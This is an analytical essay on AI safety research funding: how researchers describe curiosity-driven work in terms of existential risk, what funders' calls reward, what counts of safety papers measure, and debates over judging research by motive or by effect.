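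Newcomers have to learn that the convention exists, and they need money to do most of a project before applying for a grant to fund it. A Swiss researcher told the Good Science Project that he was "totally shocked" when he first heard that Americans applied for money for nearly finished work. Young researchers learn the convention from older colleagues, so those who train in well-funded laboratories will probably learn it sooner. Muller's group could try out new ideas because its early grants often exceeded what its projects needed. A researcher applying for her first grant has no such surplus, and if she describes what she actually plans to do, she competes with people who already know their results.

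### What happens when everyone uses the label

A funder can lose out even if it is fully aware of the decoupling. Suppose Marta's foundation, whose mission is to prevent AI deception, receives 100 proposals. In 40 of them, the applicants chose their questions to serve that mission. These 40 describe their work as deception research, and so do 10 others whose applicants chose their questions for different reasons. The label is right for 40 of the 50 proposals that carry it, or 80%. If the foundation picks 20 of those 50 at random, it can expect 16 to be mission-led.

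If all 100 applicants use the label, it is right only 40% of the time, and the expected number falls to 8:

| Who uses the label | Labelled proposals | Share that are mission-led | Expected mission-led projects among 20 awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 and 10 others | 50 | 80% | 16 |
| The 40 and 11 others | 51 | 78% | 15.7 |
| The 40 and 35 others | 75 | 53% | 10.7 |
| Everyone | 100 | 40% | 8 |

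When the eleventh outsider adopts the label, the foundation loses only about a third of a project. She can truthfully say that her relabelling did almost no harm, and it raises her chance of an award from zero to 39%. The other outsiders can reason the same way. Once they have all adopted the label, each mission-led applicant's chance of an award has fallen from 40% to 20%.

The expected number is 8 whether or not the foundation knows that everyone is using the label. The applicants have misled the foundation if it still thinks the label is 80% reliable, but not if it knows the true figure. Even then, it can't tell which 40 proposals it wants. The defence that everyone knows can therefore clear the applicants of deception, but the foundation is no better off, except that it has a reason to stop relying on the label.

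The loss is smaller if the other projects also do some good. A study chosen out of curiosity may still help prevent deception, as Stokes's argument about mixed motives suggests. If such projects are worth half as much to the foundation as mission-led ones, the total value of its 20 awards falls from 18 to 14. The foundation loses nothing if both kinds of project are worth the same to it.

A real foundation would also read the proposals instead of drawing them at random. Suppose all 100 carry the label, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the mission-led proposals and 15% of the others. This leaves 36 mission-led proposals and 9 others, so the mission-led share is back to 80%, and 20 awards drawn at random from the accepted proposals would again include 16 mission-led projects on average. A less accurate reviewer, who accepts 70% of the mission-led proposals and 40% of the others, raises the expected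 number only from 8 to about 11. To undo the dilution completely, a reviewer has to be six times as likely to accept a mission-led proposal as any other.

Reviewers can judge whether a proposal fits its stated mission when the mission has visibly shaped the research. A study of deception should include a system that could deceive someone and a way to measure whether it did. If a proposal contains only arithmetic, an expert will notice, however often the applicant mentions deception. This takes expertise and time, which can both be scarce. In the Flemish survey, 70% of reviewers admitted to at least sometimes putting too little effort into assessing a proposal, and 62% of respondents gave a score of 4 or more when asked how often non-experts had reviewed their work.

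Even a careful expert can't detect a difference in motive between two proposals with identical experiments. That difference may not matter under a restricted grant if the researchers follow their plan, but it matters a great deal if the foundation expects them to choose their own next steps. Reviewers also depend on applicants to describe the work they intend to do. If a proposal describes experiments that are already finished, a reviewer can learn how good the applicant is but not what work the grant will fund.

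## What the gap does to a field's picture of itself

Researchers also learn what their field is doing from one another's proposals, abstracts and websites, so a claim written for a funder can shape what they believe about the field. Even if funders are sceptical of the claim, students, survey authors and researchers in neighbouring fields may take it literally.

### Authors who persuade themselves

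Suppose Marta's first proposal says that her work on addition "will" help auditors, though she privately puts the chance at one in fifty. By her third renewal, she has defended the claim in talks, heard colleagues repeat it and hired two people because of it. She may now put the chance at one in five, without any new evidence. The gap between her claim and her belief has closed only because her belief has risen, so asking whether she is sincere will no longer reveal the problem.

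Experiments suggest that writing can shift opinion in this way. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported a study that 39 laboratories ran with almost 4,900 participants. People who wrote an essay against their own view ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote on a neutral topic. Stressing that writers were free to refuse made no clear difference, which counts against the usual explanation that people change their minds to justify what they freely chose. One short essay is different from years of grant proposals, so the study cannot show how far a researcher's beliefs would move.

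Kidd, Chubb and Forstenzer (2021), in *Epistemic corruption and the research impact agenda*, argue that the damage extends to academics' intellectual character. They say epistemic corruption occurs when people acquire or deepen intellectual vices, such as dogmatism or indifference to truth, because their surroundings encourage those vices. Their evidence is Chubb's 2012–2014 interviews about impact statements.

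The interviews reveal three corrupting conditions. First, funders reward exaggeration. Second, application forms leave little room for an accurate answer. One Australian social scientist, asked to state a project's findings in advance, objected that "if I can write down what I'm going to discover, I've discovered it." Third, academics who are candid can lose grants and the goodwill of superiors. A British physical scientist said that a proposal containing scientific untruths would fail, while one containing "impact fallacies" could succeed. If that is right, impact claims receive less scrutiny than the scientific claims in the same proposal.

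The interviews are good evidence that academics felt pressure to exaggerate and that some did, but poor evidence that the pressure changed anyone's character. Chubb spoke to each person for 30 to 60 minutes, and Kidd and colleagues don't describe any earlier measure of the participants' honesty or any comparison group who had never written impact statements. The invitation mentioned the challenges of the impact agenda, and the analysis sorted the answers by virtue and vice, so the study was likely to turn up complaints of this kind. Kidd and colleagues also accept that a person can act dishonestly without having a dishonest character, and that scientists gave misleadingly tidy accounts of their work long before impact statements existed.

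The interviewees who admitted to exaggerating still knew which of their claims were false. Academics who had come to believe their own exaggerations would have had nothing to admit, so interviews like these would miss the people most affected.

Kidd and colleagues use "facilitate" to cover anything from making a vice possible to rewarding it. In that broad sense, the interviews support their claim that the impact agenda facilitated the exercise of dishonesty. To support their further claim that it facilitated the development of dishonesty, they would need to follow people over time. British funders have since dropped the separate impact statement and now expect applicants to address impact throughout the proposal. A researcher could compare what the same applicants wrote before and after the change, though this would more readily show a change in conduct than in character.

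### Newcomers who take the statement literally

An organization that decouples still needs people to produce the official version of its work, and those people may believe in that version. András Tilcsik described such a case in *From Ritual to Reality*, his 2010 study of a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency formally adopted a rule-based way of setting budgets, but its leaders, whose outlook dated from the communist period, kept using their own discretion. To produce the paperwork for the new method, they hired younger people with suitable training. The recruits thought the method was right, and as they gained numbers and influence, the agency began to use it in earnest.

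The same could happen to a laboratory that describes itself as a safety group to win grants. It will attract students who want to prevent AI deception, and some of them will ask why the group has spent a year studying negative numbers. If enough of them stay and help choose what the group studies, its work will move towards the stated mission without pressure from the funder.

But Tilcsik followed a single agency, and its recruits already had the skills to do what the official policy required. Doctoral students usually learn what counts as safety research from their supervisor. A student who is told that arithmetic in small networks is deception research may teach the same thing in her own laboratory ten years later, when nobody there remembers that the description was first used to please a foundation. One of Chubb's Australian interviewees said that applicants needed advice on "how to disguise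 their actual agenda", and applicants who get that advice at least know that the description is a disguise.

Closing a gap can be painful once people have built their working lives around it. For *The Myth Incarnate*, also published in 2010, Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school in the United States. Accountability had been the school's official policy, but teachers had largely run their classrooms as they saw fit. Then a new principal began to enforce the policy and monitor the teachers. They called the result "turmoil" and no longer knew what to expect or how to judge their own work. They came to remember the old arrangement as orderly and successful, and organized against the principal.

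Hallett's study suggests what would happen if a funder ignored a gap between mission and practice for years and then insisted on the stated mission. The researchers might sincerely answer that they had been carrying out the mission all along, and they would be the main witnesses to what the field used to be like. The study doesn't show whether the children learned more under the old arrangement or the new one, so the turmoil it describes doesn't prove that enforcement was a mistake.

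### Surveys by label and criticism that misses

Relabelling makes a label less useful for choosing between applicants, and it also distorts totals. Suppose a survey counts 200 people as working on AI deception, and a donor thinks 150 would be enough. If 120 of the 200 adopted the label for other reasons and their work has no bearing on deception, only 80 people are working on the problem, but the donor funds another problem that looks more neglected. Government budgets can mislead in the same way if officials add up grants by title. The people the survey miscounted are best placed to correct the total, but they benefit from the label.

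Criticism of the stated aim also stops affecting the work. If someone shows that auditors could never use Marta's method, she can replace the paragraph about auditors and carry on, because their needs never guided her experiments. She can also tell critics who call the method useless that it is basic research, and answer those who call arithmetic a minor question by pointing to the danger of deceptive AI. Agre described something similar in early AI, where researchers could answer any objection to the narrow meaning of "planning" by falling back on the broad one.

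Outside criticism may also reach a field less often if its members rarely work with outsiders. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers collaborate across AI safety and AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They selected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, sorted them by keywords, and mapped who had written papers together. They found that 83.1% of the co-authorship links joined people in the same field.

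Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had used keywords from both lists, so the camps are less separate than the figure suggests. People can also read and answer critics without writing papers with them. The figure shows that the two groups seldom collaborate, which makes it easier for safety researchers to miss objections from ethics researchers, but it doesn't show whether they actually miss them.

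### How AI safety researchers define their field

People use at least two definitions of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish a group's manifest concept, which its members think they apply, from its operative concept, which governs how they sort cases. They think the manifest concept of AI safety is broad, so that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The operative concept is often narrower and covers mainly catastrophes that future systems might cause. Researchers who would accept the broad definition still tend to treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal.

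Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two papers could report similar experiments while only one presents them as a contribution to the safety of future systems. Justifying that framing requires the extra premise that lessons from today's systems will carry over to later, more capable ones. The premise may be plausible, but the experiments do not test it. In practice, the researchers who state it are those who already believe the field is about catastrophe, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this works as gatekeeping. In Marta's case, one paragraph about future AI could decide whether others count her as a safety researcher, even though her results would be the same without it.

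Their evidence for the operative concept is mostly more statements, such as the welcome page of the AI Alignment Forum (a website for safety researchers) and the introductions to well-known papers. These show how people in the field talk to one another and to newcomers, but not how they choose experiments, and those choices may follow neither definition. The research itself is better evidence of how they choose, and several groups have tried to count it.

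### What counts of safety papers measure

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, that they had found by November 2023. They excluded any paper whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example image classifiers that fail when some training examples are mislabeled. Only a few papers directly discussed existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that the field's breadth challenges the common view that AI safety is mainly about existential risk.

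Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search terms partly explain this result. They looked for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard word in statistics for methods that tolerate bad data. They also left out the online forums where people worried about existential risk publish much of their work, and included preprints only when other papers led to them. They acknowledge both limits. Screening by stated motivation also lets in papers whose authors added a sentence about motivation for a reviewer, and excludes useful studies whose authors didn't add one.

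*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a larger count, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. The models identified 2,182 safety papers, whose share of all papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% over the period. Interpretability, the study of how AI systems work inside, was the largest topic, with 761 papers (34.9%). Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses, had 422, and training systems to behave as intended had 398.

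Someone could cite all 2,182 papers to show that AI safety is a serious effort against extinction, or cite only the four topics that sound most like catastrophe to show the opposite: scheming and deception, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, methods for controlling untrustworthy AI, and biological risk. Silva treats the 28 papers on these topics, or 1.3% of the total, as the amount of research on catastrophic risk. Adding interpretability would raise the share to 36%, but one cannot tell from the count whether to add it.

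The classification rules explain why. Silva told the models to count interpretability as safety if it gave general insight into how AI systems represent things or reason, even in toy systems. Marta's study of addition would probably qualify whether she cared about deception, auditors or only numbers. Each paper also had a single main topic, so a study that used interpretability to catch a scheming model might appear under interpretability instead of among the 28. A paper on dangerous capabilities might be about ordinary crime rather than extinction.

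We can't settle the question from the abstracts either. In 37% of the safety papers, the researchers described no harm in the abstract, but researchers may worry about extinction without mentioning it, or mention it out of habit. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, but Silva did not count catastrophic risk as such a harm, so this figure doesn't measure concern about existential risk. The models also rated how central safety was to each paper. A second model gave the same rating 85% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance, because most papers passed.

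The definition of safety matters more than any of these errors. Silva compared the new labels with Roytburg and Miller's for papers in both collections. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva's first-stage model put only 27% in the same category. It classed 31% as research on reliability or explanation, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. The labels differed mainly because Roytburg and Miller counted all work on robustness as safety.

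Even a perfect classification would not measure how much effort goes into reducing existential risk. Silva's count leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, and treats a two-month project the same as a three-year one. It also cannot show whether the work would help. To judge that, someone would have to read whole papers and talk to their authors about what each project is supposed to change and how likely that change is. This would be feasible for a random sample of a hundred papers, and funders would learn more from it than from another count of thousands of abstracts.

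### Wentworth's charge

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an independent researcher, published *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post about the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He argues that most people in the field choose easy problems over ones that plausibly stand between humanity and survival. He compares them to the drunk in the old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see.

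He explains this partly by selection. In his example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of support. Alice works on how to make an AI system reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check on it. She comes to understand why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges who won. He gets small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him, although nobody can easily measure whether his work has made human survival more likely. When this happens across a field, most of the researchers who remain are like Bob.

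Wentworth also describes a researcher called Carol, who glimpses the hard problem, sees no way to start and turns back to something easier without quite noticing. She may persuade herself that she is making marginal progress, or that future AI systems will solve the hard part. Most often, he thinks, she doesn't consider whether her work is useful, because the people around her in the field act as if it is.

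If Wentworth is right, a field's description of itself can be wrong even if nobody in it lies. Bob's proposals may be accurate and his motives pure. The gap appears only when someone describes the combined work of all the researchers like Bob as an effort to prevent extinction. Rules against exaggeration in individual proposals would not remove the gap.

His critics can reasonably answer that researchers who test ideas on existing systems can find out they are wrong, while those who theorize about systems that don't exist may stay wrong for years. Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly say that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. If the first dangerous systems resemble current ones, Bob is looking in roughly the right place. But this answer also assumes that lessons carry forward, which may be true for debate and false for some other method.

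Another answer is that solving easier problems can help with harder ones. Bob's results may give the next researcher a starting point that Alice lacked, and better AI systems may help with problems that people cannot solve alone. Wentworth lists hopes like these among Carol's rationalizations, but that doesn't refute them. He says that anyone turning away from a hard problem will always find some excuse. This makes his diagnosis difficult to test, because a sound reason for choosing an easier problem would look like an excuse to him.

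Wentworth's own remedy has a similar weakness. He wants the field to recruit people with about the skill of a physicist a few years past the doctorate, because they tend to immediately see ways to start on the hard problems. But Bob sees ways to start too, and physicists may be drawn to the parts of a problem that suit physics, which would be another case of the streetlight effect. Wentworth needs separate evidence that the problems they choose are the ones that matter, and in this post he assumes his main claim and links to arguments elsewhere.

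Silva's figures fit part of Wentworth's account. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. But there were only 34 safety papers in 2020, so the number on agent foundations went from 6 to about 8. Hardly anyone had left the topic, at least at these conferences, but almost all of the growth went elsewhere. Selection would produce that pattern, and so would a sound judgement that other topics were more promising. Wentworth says his selection model is compatible with the easy problems being the right ones. He gives a good reason to expect a drift towards them, but little evidence of how much harm it has done.

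### When talk draws practice after it

Talking about an ideal may also bring practice closer to it. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen made this argument about companies in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013). When managers announce social or environmental ideals that the company doesn't yet meet, they may give employees and critics a standard to hold them to. If people could describe only what they already do, they would set themselves lower aims. Marta may never have thought about auditors until a foundation asked how her work might help. After writing the paragraph, she may start choosing experiments that would make it true.

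In the agency Tilcsik studied, this happened only once people who believed in the official policy and knew how to carry it out had the power to do so. The stated aim must also be definite enough for someone to notice failure. If Marta promises a tool for auditors, an auditor can ask to try it, but it would be much harder for anyone to tell that she had failed to reduce existential risk.

Silva's figures give some support to the optimistic view. Between 2020 and 2025, papers on attacking, defending or constraining AI systems and testing them for danger rose from 18% to 60% of safety papers, while those on interpreting and monitoring them fell from 56% to 33%. The field moved from understanding AI systems towards making them safer, which is closer to what it tells the public it does. But companies released chat systems to millions of people in those years and had commercial reasons to stop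 them from misbehaving, so the same shift could have happened without any talk of extinction.

Aspirational talk can change practice only while people can still see that the two differ. Once people in a field believe they already do what they say, they lose their main reason to change. The recruits in Tilcsik's study knew that the agency was not following its own budget rules. But a student who has learned that whatever her laboratory does is safety research does not know that its practice differs from its stated mission, and neither does a donor who reads the totals by label.

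## Judging safety researchers who explain curiosity-driven work by existential risk

Marta's study of addition resembles a real one from 2023, in which Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small neural network had learned modular addition, the kind people use when they add hours on a clock. Modular addition doesn't require a neural network, but other researchers have since built on the result and tried out their methods on the same network. Someone doing such a study may have to mention extinction to get money, depending on what the funders ask for.

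### What the 2025 funding call rewarded

In early 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published a *Request for Proposals* offering about $40 million over five months for technical research in 21 areas. The foundation marked eight of these areas as favourites and warned that proposals in three would face a high bar. Most of the favourites were about making AI systems misbehave in tests, or about catching and preventing such behaviour.

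Marta could have made an honest case for funding without mentioning deception. One of the unmarked areas was toy models, which are small networks that researchers build to study a single phenomenon. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 areas, cites Nanda's network as a concrete example of success. The foundation was also concerned that researchers might rely too heavily on that network and others much like it, and asked for other kinds. Applicants had to choose a network that was likely to teach them something new, and the foundation preferred projects with some connection to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A second study of addition might well have lost to a more original proposal.

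She would have found it harder to pass her work off as one of the favourites. Of the seven areas concerned with making models more transparent, only practical applications had a star, and the guide required applicants in that area to compare their methods with the strongest ones that don't look inside the model. An applicant who promised to catch deceptive answers but proposed only experiments on addition would have had nothing to compare.

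The call also gave applicants less reason to overclaim than the British impact statements did. The foundation said it might ask them to connect their proposals to its worries that AI systems about as capable as people might pursue goals nobody gave them, and that current safety methods might fail on far more capable systems. But it called this kind of misbehaviour speculative and the reasons to expect it "plausible (but not conclusive)". In the guide, it also listed some theoretical questions that "aren't directly related to risks from powerful AI", because answering them might produce a better theory of how networks learn. An applicant who claimed only a small chance of helping would have sounded much like the funder. But she couldn't know how that claim would fare against bolder ones, and the first stage's 300-word limit left little room for an indirect argument.

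The daggers have more to do with curiosity. One marked new kinds of network that would be easier to understand, and another marked conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, including research on the nature of agency. According to the guide, both topics have had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to [their] tractability". The foundation apparently suspected that people chose them because they were interesting. It also admitted that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones.

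These reasons for a high bar differ because years of work with little progress are evidence about the topic, while a shortage of expert reviewers is a fact about the funder. A researcher who loses a grant because of that shortage has learned nothing about whether her question is worth asking. The foundation acknowledged that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and that its priorities would probably change, and it did not claim to have found the most important areas.

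### How the money has moved since

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed its programme on "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI", partly to correct the impression that it opposed the technology. Its *AI Program Update* (2025) said that most of its grants were still meant to prevent catastrophes and that the foundation would choose them as before. A grantee who rewrote her proposals to sound more optimistic about AI would therefore have been responding only to the change of name.

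A more substantial change came in July 2026, when the foundation committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit founded a month earlier. This was four times what it had planned to spend on the whole 2025 call. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The group wants to find methods that people can trust more for making AI systems pursue intended aims, or to show why this is hard. Its founders include researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to neural networks.

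One can reasonably argue that this change follows the evidence. Resolution expects AI systems to do much of its research, and argues that theory is a better way to filter their ideas because a proof is worth many experiments. If so, theory becomes a better investment as AI improves. This argument comes from the group that received the money, but the change was also less abrupt than it looks. In its 2025 call, the foundation had already asked for a more principled theory that would hold for systems far beyond human ability, so it may just have found a team it trusted to do the work. A mathematician who in 2025 had disguised her theory as research on tricking chatbots to earn a star would have misjudged where the foundation was heading.

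Another change is harder to explain. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications for a call on using AI to improve forecasting and reasoning. Eighteen days later, it wrote in a notice on its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than it had announced. The notice gives no reason. The foundation may have learned something about the value of forecasting research, or it may have lost interest, and applicants had to decide what to do next without knowing which.

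Funding also depends on the stock market. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic had done so by November, when Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen to safety funding if the value of AI companies collapsed. He suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have much of their wealth in AI. Market swings could end good projects or sustain weak ones even if nobody changed their mind about the research. One commenter on Chen's questions thought a crash might not matter much, since safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled.

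Researchers can now turn to more funders than a few years ago, which weakens the argument that they must relabel their work to stay funded. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* invited projects of one to three years on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of advanced AI, with some grants above $5 million. A researcher who mainly wants to understand networks could tell that funder at least part of her aim quite directly. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* began looking for founders to start ambitious safety initiatives. But competition is still severe. UK AISI received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project and announced 60 grantees.

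Funders also help write the theories of impact they later read. Staff at the British institute worked with the applicants behind 101 shortlisted proposals to "sharpen their theory of change" (another name for a theory of impact). *Coefficient Giving*, a page from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, describes a placement in which trainees may pitch neglected work to potential grantees. If a funder suggested the project or improved the argument for it, the proposal is less reliable evidence of what the researcher thought at the start, and the funder would have a weak case for claiming the argument misled it.

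### The dispute over motive

In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo (2024), then a researcher at OpenAI, tried to define safety work without reference to anyone's motives. AI research is commonly divided into alignment research, which helps make AI systems pursue intended aims, and capabilities research, which makes them able to do more. Ngo thinks people can rarely sort research this way by its effects. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars, for example, ended up with laws that govern objects on Earth. Methods for looking inside a network may let people inspect its reasoning and also improve its performance. Researchers who disagree about how AI could go wrong will also disagree about which effects are good.

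Ngo proposes placing research on a scale according to two features typical of alignment work. Alignment research tends to focus on the worst a system might do, even if only rarely, while most machine learning research tries to improve average performance. Alignment research also tends to study the internal processes that produce a system's behaviour. Work with both features lies at the alignment end. Marta's study examines internal processes but doesn't really address worst-case behaviour, since a small network does no serious harm by getting a sum wrong. Ngo puts mechanistic interpretability, which takes networks apart to find out how they compute, fairly close to the alignment end. A later reviewer of the post suggested more features, such as whether the research is precise and whether it also helps explain what humans want. An outsider can check all these features without asking why the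 researchers did the work.

One commenter under the post wanted to define alignment research by the researcher's intent. By that definition, someone who studies neural networks purely out of fascination is doing basic science, which the commenter didn't object to, though they thought switching to alignment would be better. The commenter thought motives are easier to judge than effects because people usually state them, and researchers know their own motives better than they can know the long-term results of their work.

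People may well state their motives honestly when nothing depends on the answer, but they have a reason not to when a grant depends on it. Ngo replied that, under this definition, grants would go only to people who express "the right shibboleths". He also complained that he would have to find out how close a stranger was to the safety community before he could tell whether their paper was alignment research.

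Ngo's main example was Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who did much to establish mechanistic interpretability. Ngo thinks Olah has done more than almost anyone to benefit alignment. After talking to him, Ngo was confident that Olah cares about alignment, but could not say whether his motives were 10% fascination and 90% alignment or the other way round. He doubted that anyone could meaningfully measure this. An outsider who had only read Marta's proposal would know far less about her motives than Ngo knew about Olah's.

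The two turned out to agree that funders should judge whether the proposed research seems useful for alignment and ignore what the researcher intends. The commenter meant the definition by motive as advice to researchers who want to do good. So even the commenter, who cared most about motive, would not have refused Marta a grant for being curious.

Ngo and another commenter still disagreed about whom to hire. Ngo would rather see an interpretability team hire someone who is fascinated by networks and seldom thinks about alignment than someone who cares deeply about alignment and finds networks dull. The other commenter preferred the person who cares about alignment, and cited Sam Marks, who tries to make interpretability techniques useful and, in the commenter's view, achieves more than most people in the field by doing so. But the commenter also said that Marks builds on the work of people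 who had not started from a practical goal. If that is right, the field needs both kinds of researcher, though the example doesn't show in what proportion.

Ngo argues from the history of science that intrinsic interest is one of the best predictors of important breakthroughs, citing Darwin and Newton. But historians remember the curious people who succeeded. To show that curiosity predicts success, Ngo would also need to count the equally curious people who found nothing. Darwin also had no particular problem to solve by a deadline. Even if Ngo is right, his argument supports funding curious people, not letting them hide their curiosity. A foundation that agreed with him would want to know that Marta has wondered about numbers for years.

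Oliver Habryka, who runs the team behind the forum LessWrong, disagreed with Ngo on a different point. He called Olah's work approximately irrelevant to alignment and said that Olah's motives basically explained why. When someone asked whether he had inferred that the work was useless from Olah's reasons for doing it, he said he had not. He was relying on detailed views about what makes alignment hard, and by those views Olah's work was interesting but about as relevant as that of leading capabilities researchers. Another participant wrongly guessed that he would accept only agent foundations and similar theory. Habryka listed a wide range of work that he thought more relevant than Olah's, including the research on debate that Wentworth later used as his example of an easy problem.

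Ngo and Habryka would disagree about Olah even if they knew his motives. Whether his results are relevant depends on which of them is right about the problem, not on whether he works to prevent extinction or for pleasure. Much of the suspicion of researchers like Marta is disagreement of this kind. Someone who thinks studying addition can't help with deception may conclude that she doesn't believe it can either, but she might have a different view of the problem.

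Some people at funders do pay attention to motive. In the LessWrong thread *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), Max Nadeau of Coefficient Giving estimated the foundation's recent spending on ambitious safety research, including about $40 million in a year for mathematical work aimed at stronger guarantees. He counted only projects by people who were trying to reduce the risk from misaligned AI and who knew LessWrong's discussions very well. Nadeau was answering a complaint about funding, not stating the rules for getting a grant, and he said there were other reasonable ways to count. But a curious mathematician who read his comment might conclude that sounding like a regular on the forum would help them get a grant, which is what Ngo had warned about.

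### Toy experiments and talk of catastrophe

Some researchers start with the danger and end up running a toy experiment because they can't test the danger directly. A forum commenter with experience in AI research described how a researcher who decides that alignment might be important looks for an experiment, can't observe harms that may lie years ahead, and so tests something similar in a toy setting or on a small model. When she presents the results, she cites the long-term harm to explain why they matter. The commenter compared her to a psychologist who sets out to understand the nature of the mind and ends up studying twenty undergraduates because that is what the budget allows.

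The commenter was replying to a complaint that people in the field blur such boundaries to gain power, and agreed that some do. But this researcher's stated motive is her real one. She may still express more confidence than she has, if she writes as though the small model settles something about future systems while privately doubting it. Marta worked in the opposite direction, starting with a question she liked and then looking for a danger to attach to it, though the two could still publish nearly identical papers.

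The same commenter says that academics know how to read such introductions, but that AI companies are different because researchers make many of the important decisions there. A company can have a "long-term safety research" team that works mostly on toy and short-term problems, and nobody inside finds this odd. Outsiders who see the team's name on an organization chart may think the company is doing more about distant dangers than it is, even if no individual researcher has exaggerated.

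Interviews with people in the field don't show how many researchers are like Marta. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, published on LessWrong in 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 people who work on AI safety about how advanced AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what to do about it. The mistakes they thought the field had made included relying too much on theoretical arguments, being insular and lacking independent thought. Without independent thought, a researcher who adopted her theory of impact from respected colleagues may sincerely believe it without ever having examined it. But McLean asked about strategy, and his interviewees' opinions of the field reveal little about why they chose their own projects.

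The usual reply to suspicion about motives is that every camp has mixed motives, so treating them as disqualifying would rule out almost all research. People who run experiments on current models get publishable results and good job offers, and people who do theory get to spend their days on beautiful mathematics. Safety researchers at AI companies may own shares in them, and critics of interpretability often have their own research programmes that would benefit if interpretability lost its funding.

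This is a good reason not to dismiss a result because of who produced it or why. Researchers still have to explain how their work is supposed to help, and the camps can differ in whether they can say what finding would make them stop. Interpretability is a useful case because its researchers have publicly stated and revised their theory of impact for several years.

### Interpretability's changing theory of impact

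In 2022 Nanda published a list of about twenty ways in which interpretability might reduce the risk from AI. For example, auditors might use it to check a system for deception before release, or researchers might use it to find out whether the dangers people worry about are real. The list may be long because interpretability is a general-purpose tool, like the microscope, and such tools should have many uses. But a researcher who had already decided to study neural networks could also pick a justification from the list, and switch to another if someone refuted the first.

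In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie disputed many of the proposed benefits of interpretability research. He argued that using it to detect deception was out of reach and that other methods often looked more promising. The stated aims later became more definite than a list of twenty possible benefits. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the company was aiming for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027, a goal it can plainly fail to reach.

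Open Philanthropy noted in its 2025 call for proposals that interpretability had so far had limited real-world applications and had seldom outperformed methods that treat the model as a black box. The foundation still wanted to fund interpretability work, but it favored researchers who would compare their techniques with those methods.

In December 2025, Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks because progress had been disappointing. They now start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose a measurable proxy task, and use whatever method works best, even if it involves no interpretability. They still leave room for curiosity, but they limit the time spent on open-ended exploration and want its findings eventually validated on a task.

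The team's change of direction counts against the view that its talk of safety was always a pretext. Its members had said that their work was meant to make AI safer, and they gave up much of it when they saw that it was not helping as they had hoped. Someone who only wanted to know how networks add would have had no reason to stop. But the change doesn't show that stated aims had guided the work all along. Complete reverse-engineering might have been a sensible bet that failed or an enjoyable project that people questioned too late, and the announcement is consistent with either. The company that employs the team also sells AI models and may value useful techniques for reasons other than safety.

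Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that researchers were still making progress, for instance in finding simpler circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. He also thinks real understanding is more likely to stay useful as AI systems change than techniques tuned to current ones. If Gao is right, a researcher can work towards complete understanding for years, show few practical benefits and still be acting on her theory of impact.

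In Braun's thread, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote that interpretability had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have done other things. He also thought that its air of ambition had made the research considerably worse, and he wished that people had either turned to practical problems earlier or claimed less about their progress. The second wish concerns a possible gap in confidence, and researchers could have claimed less without changing any experiments.

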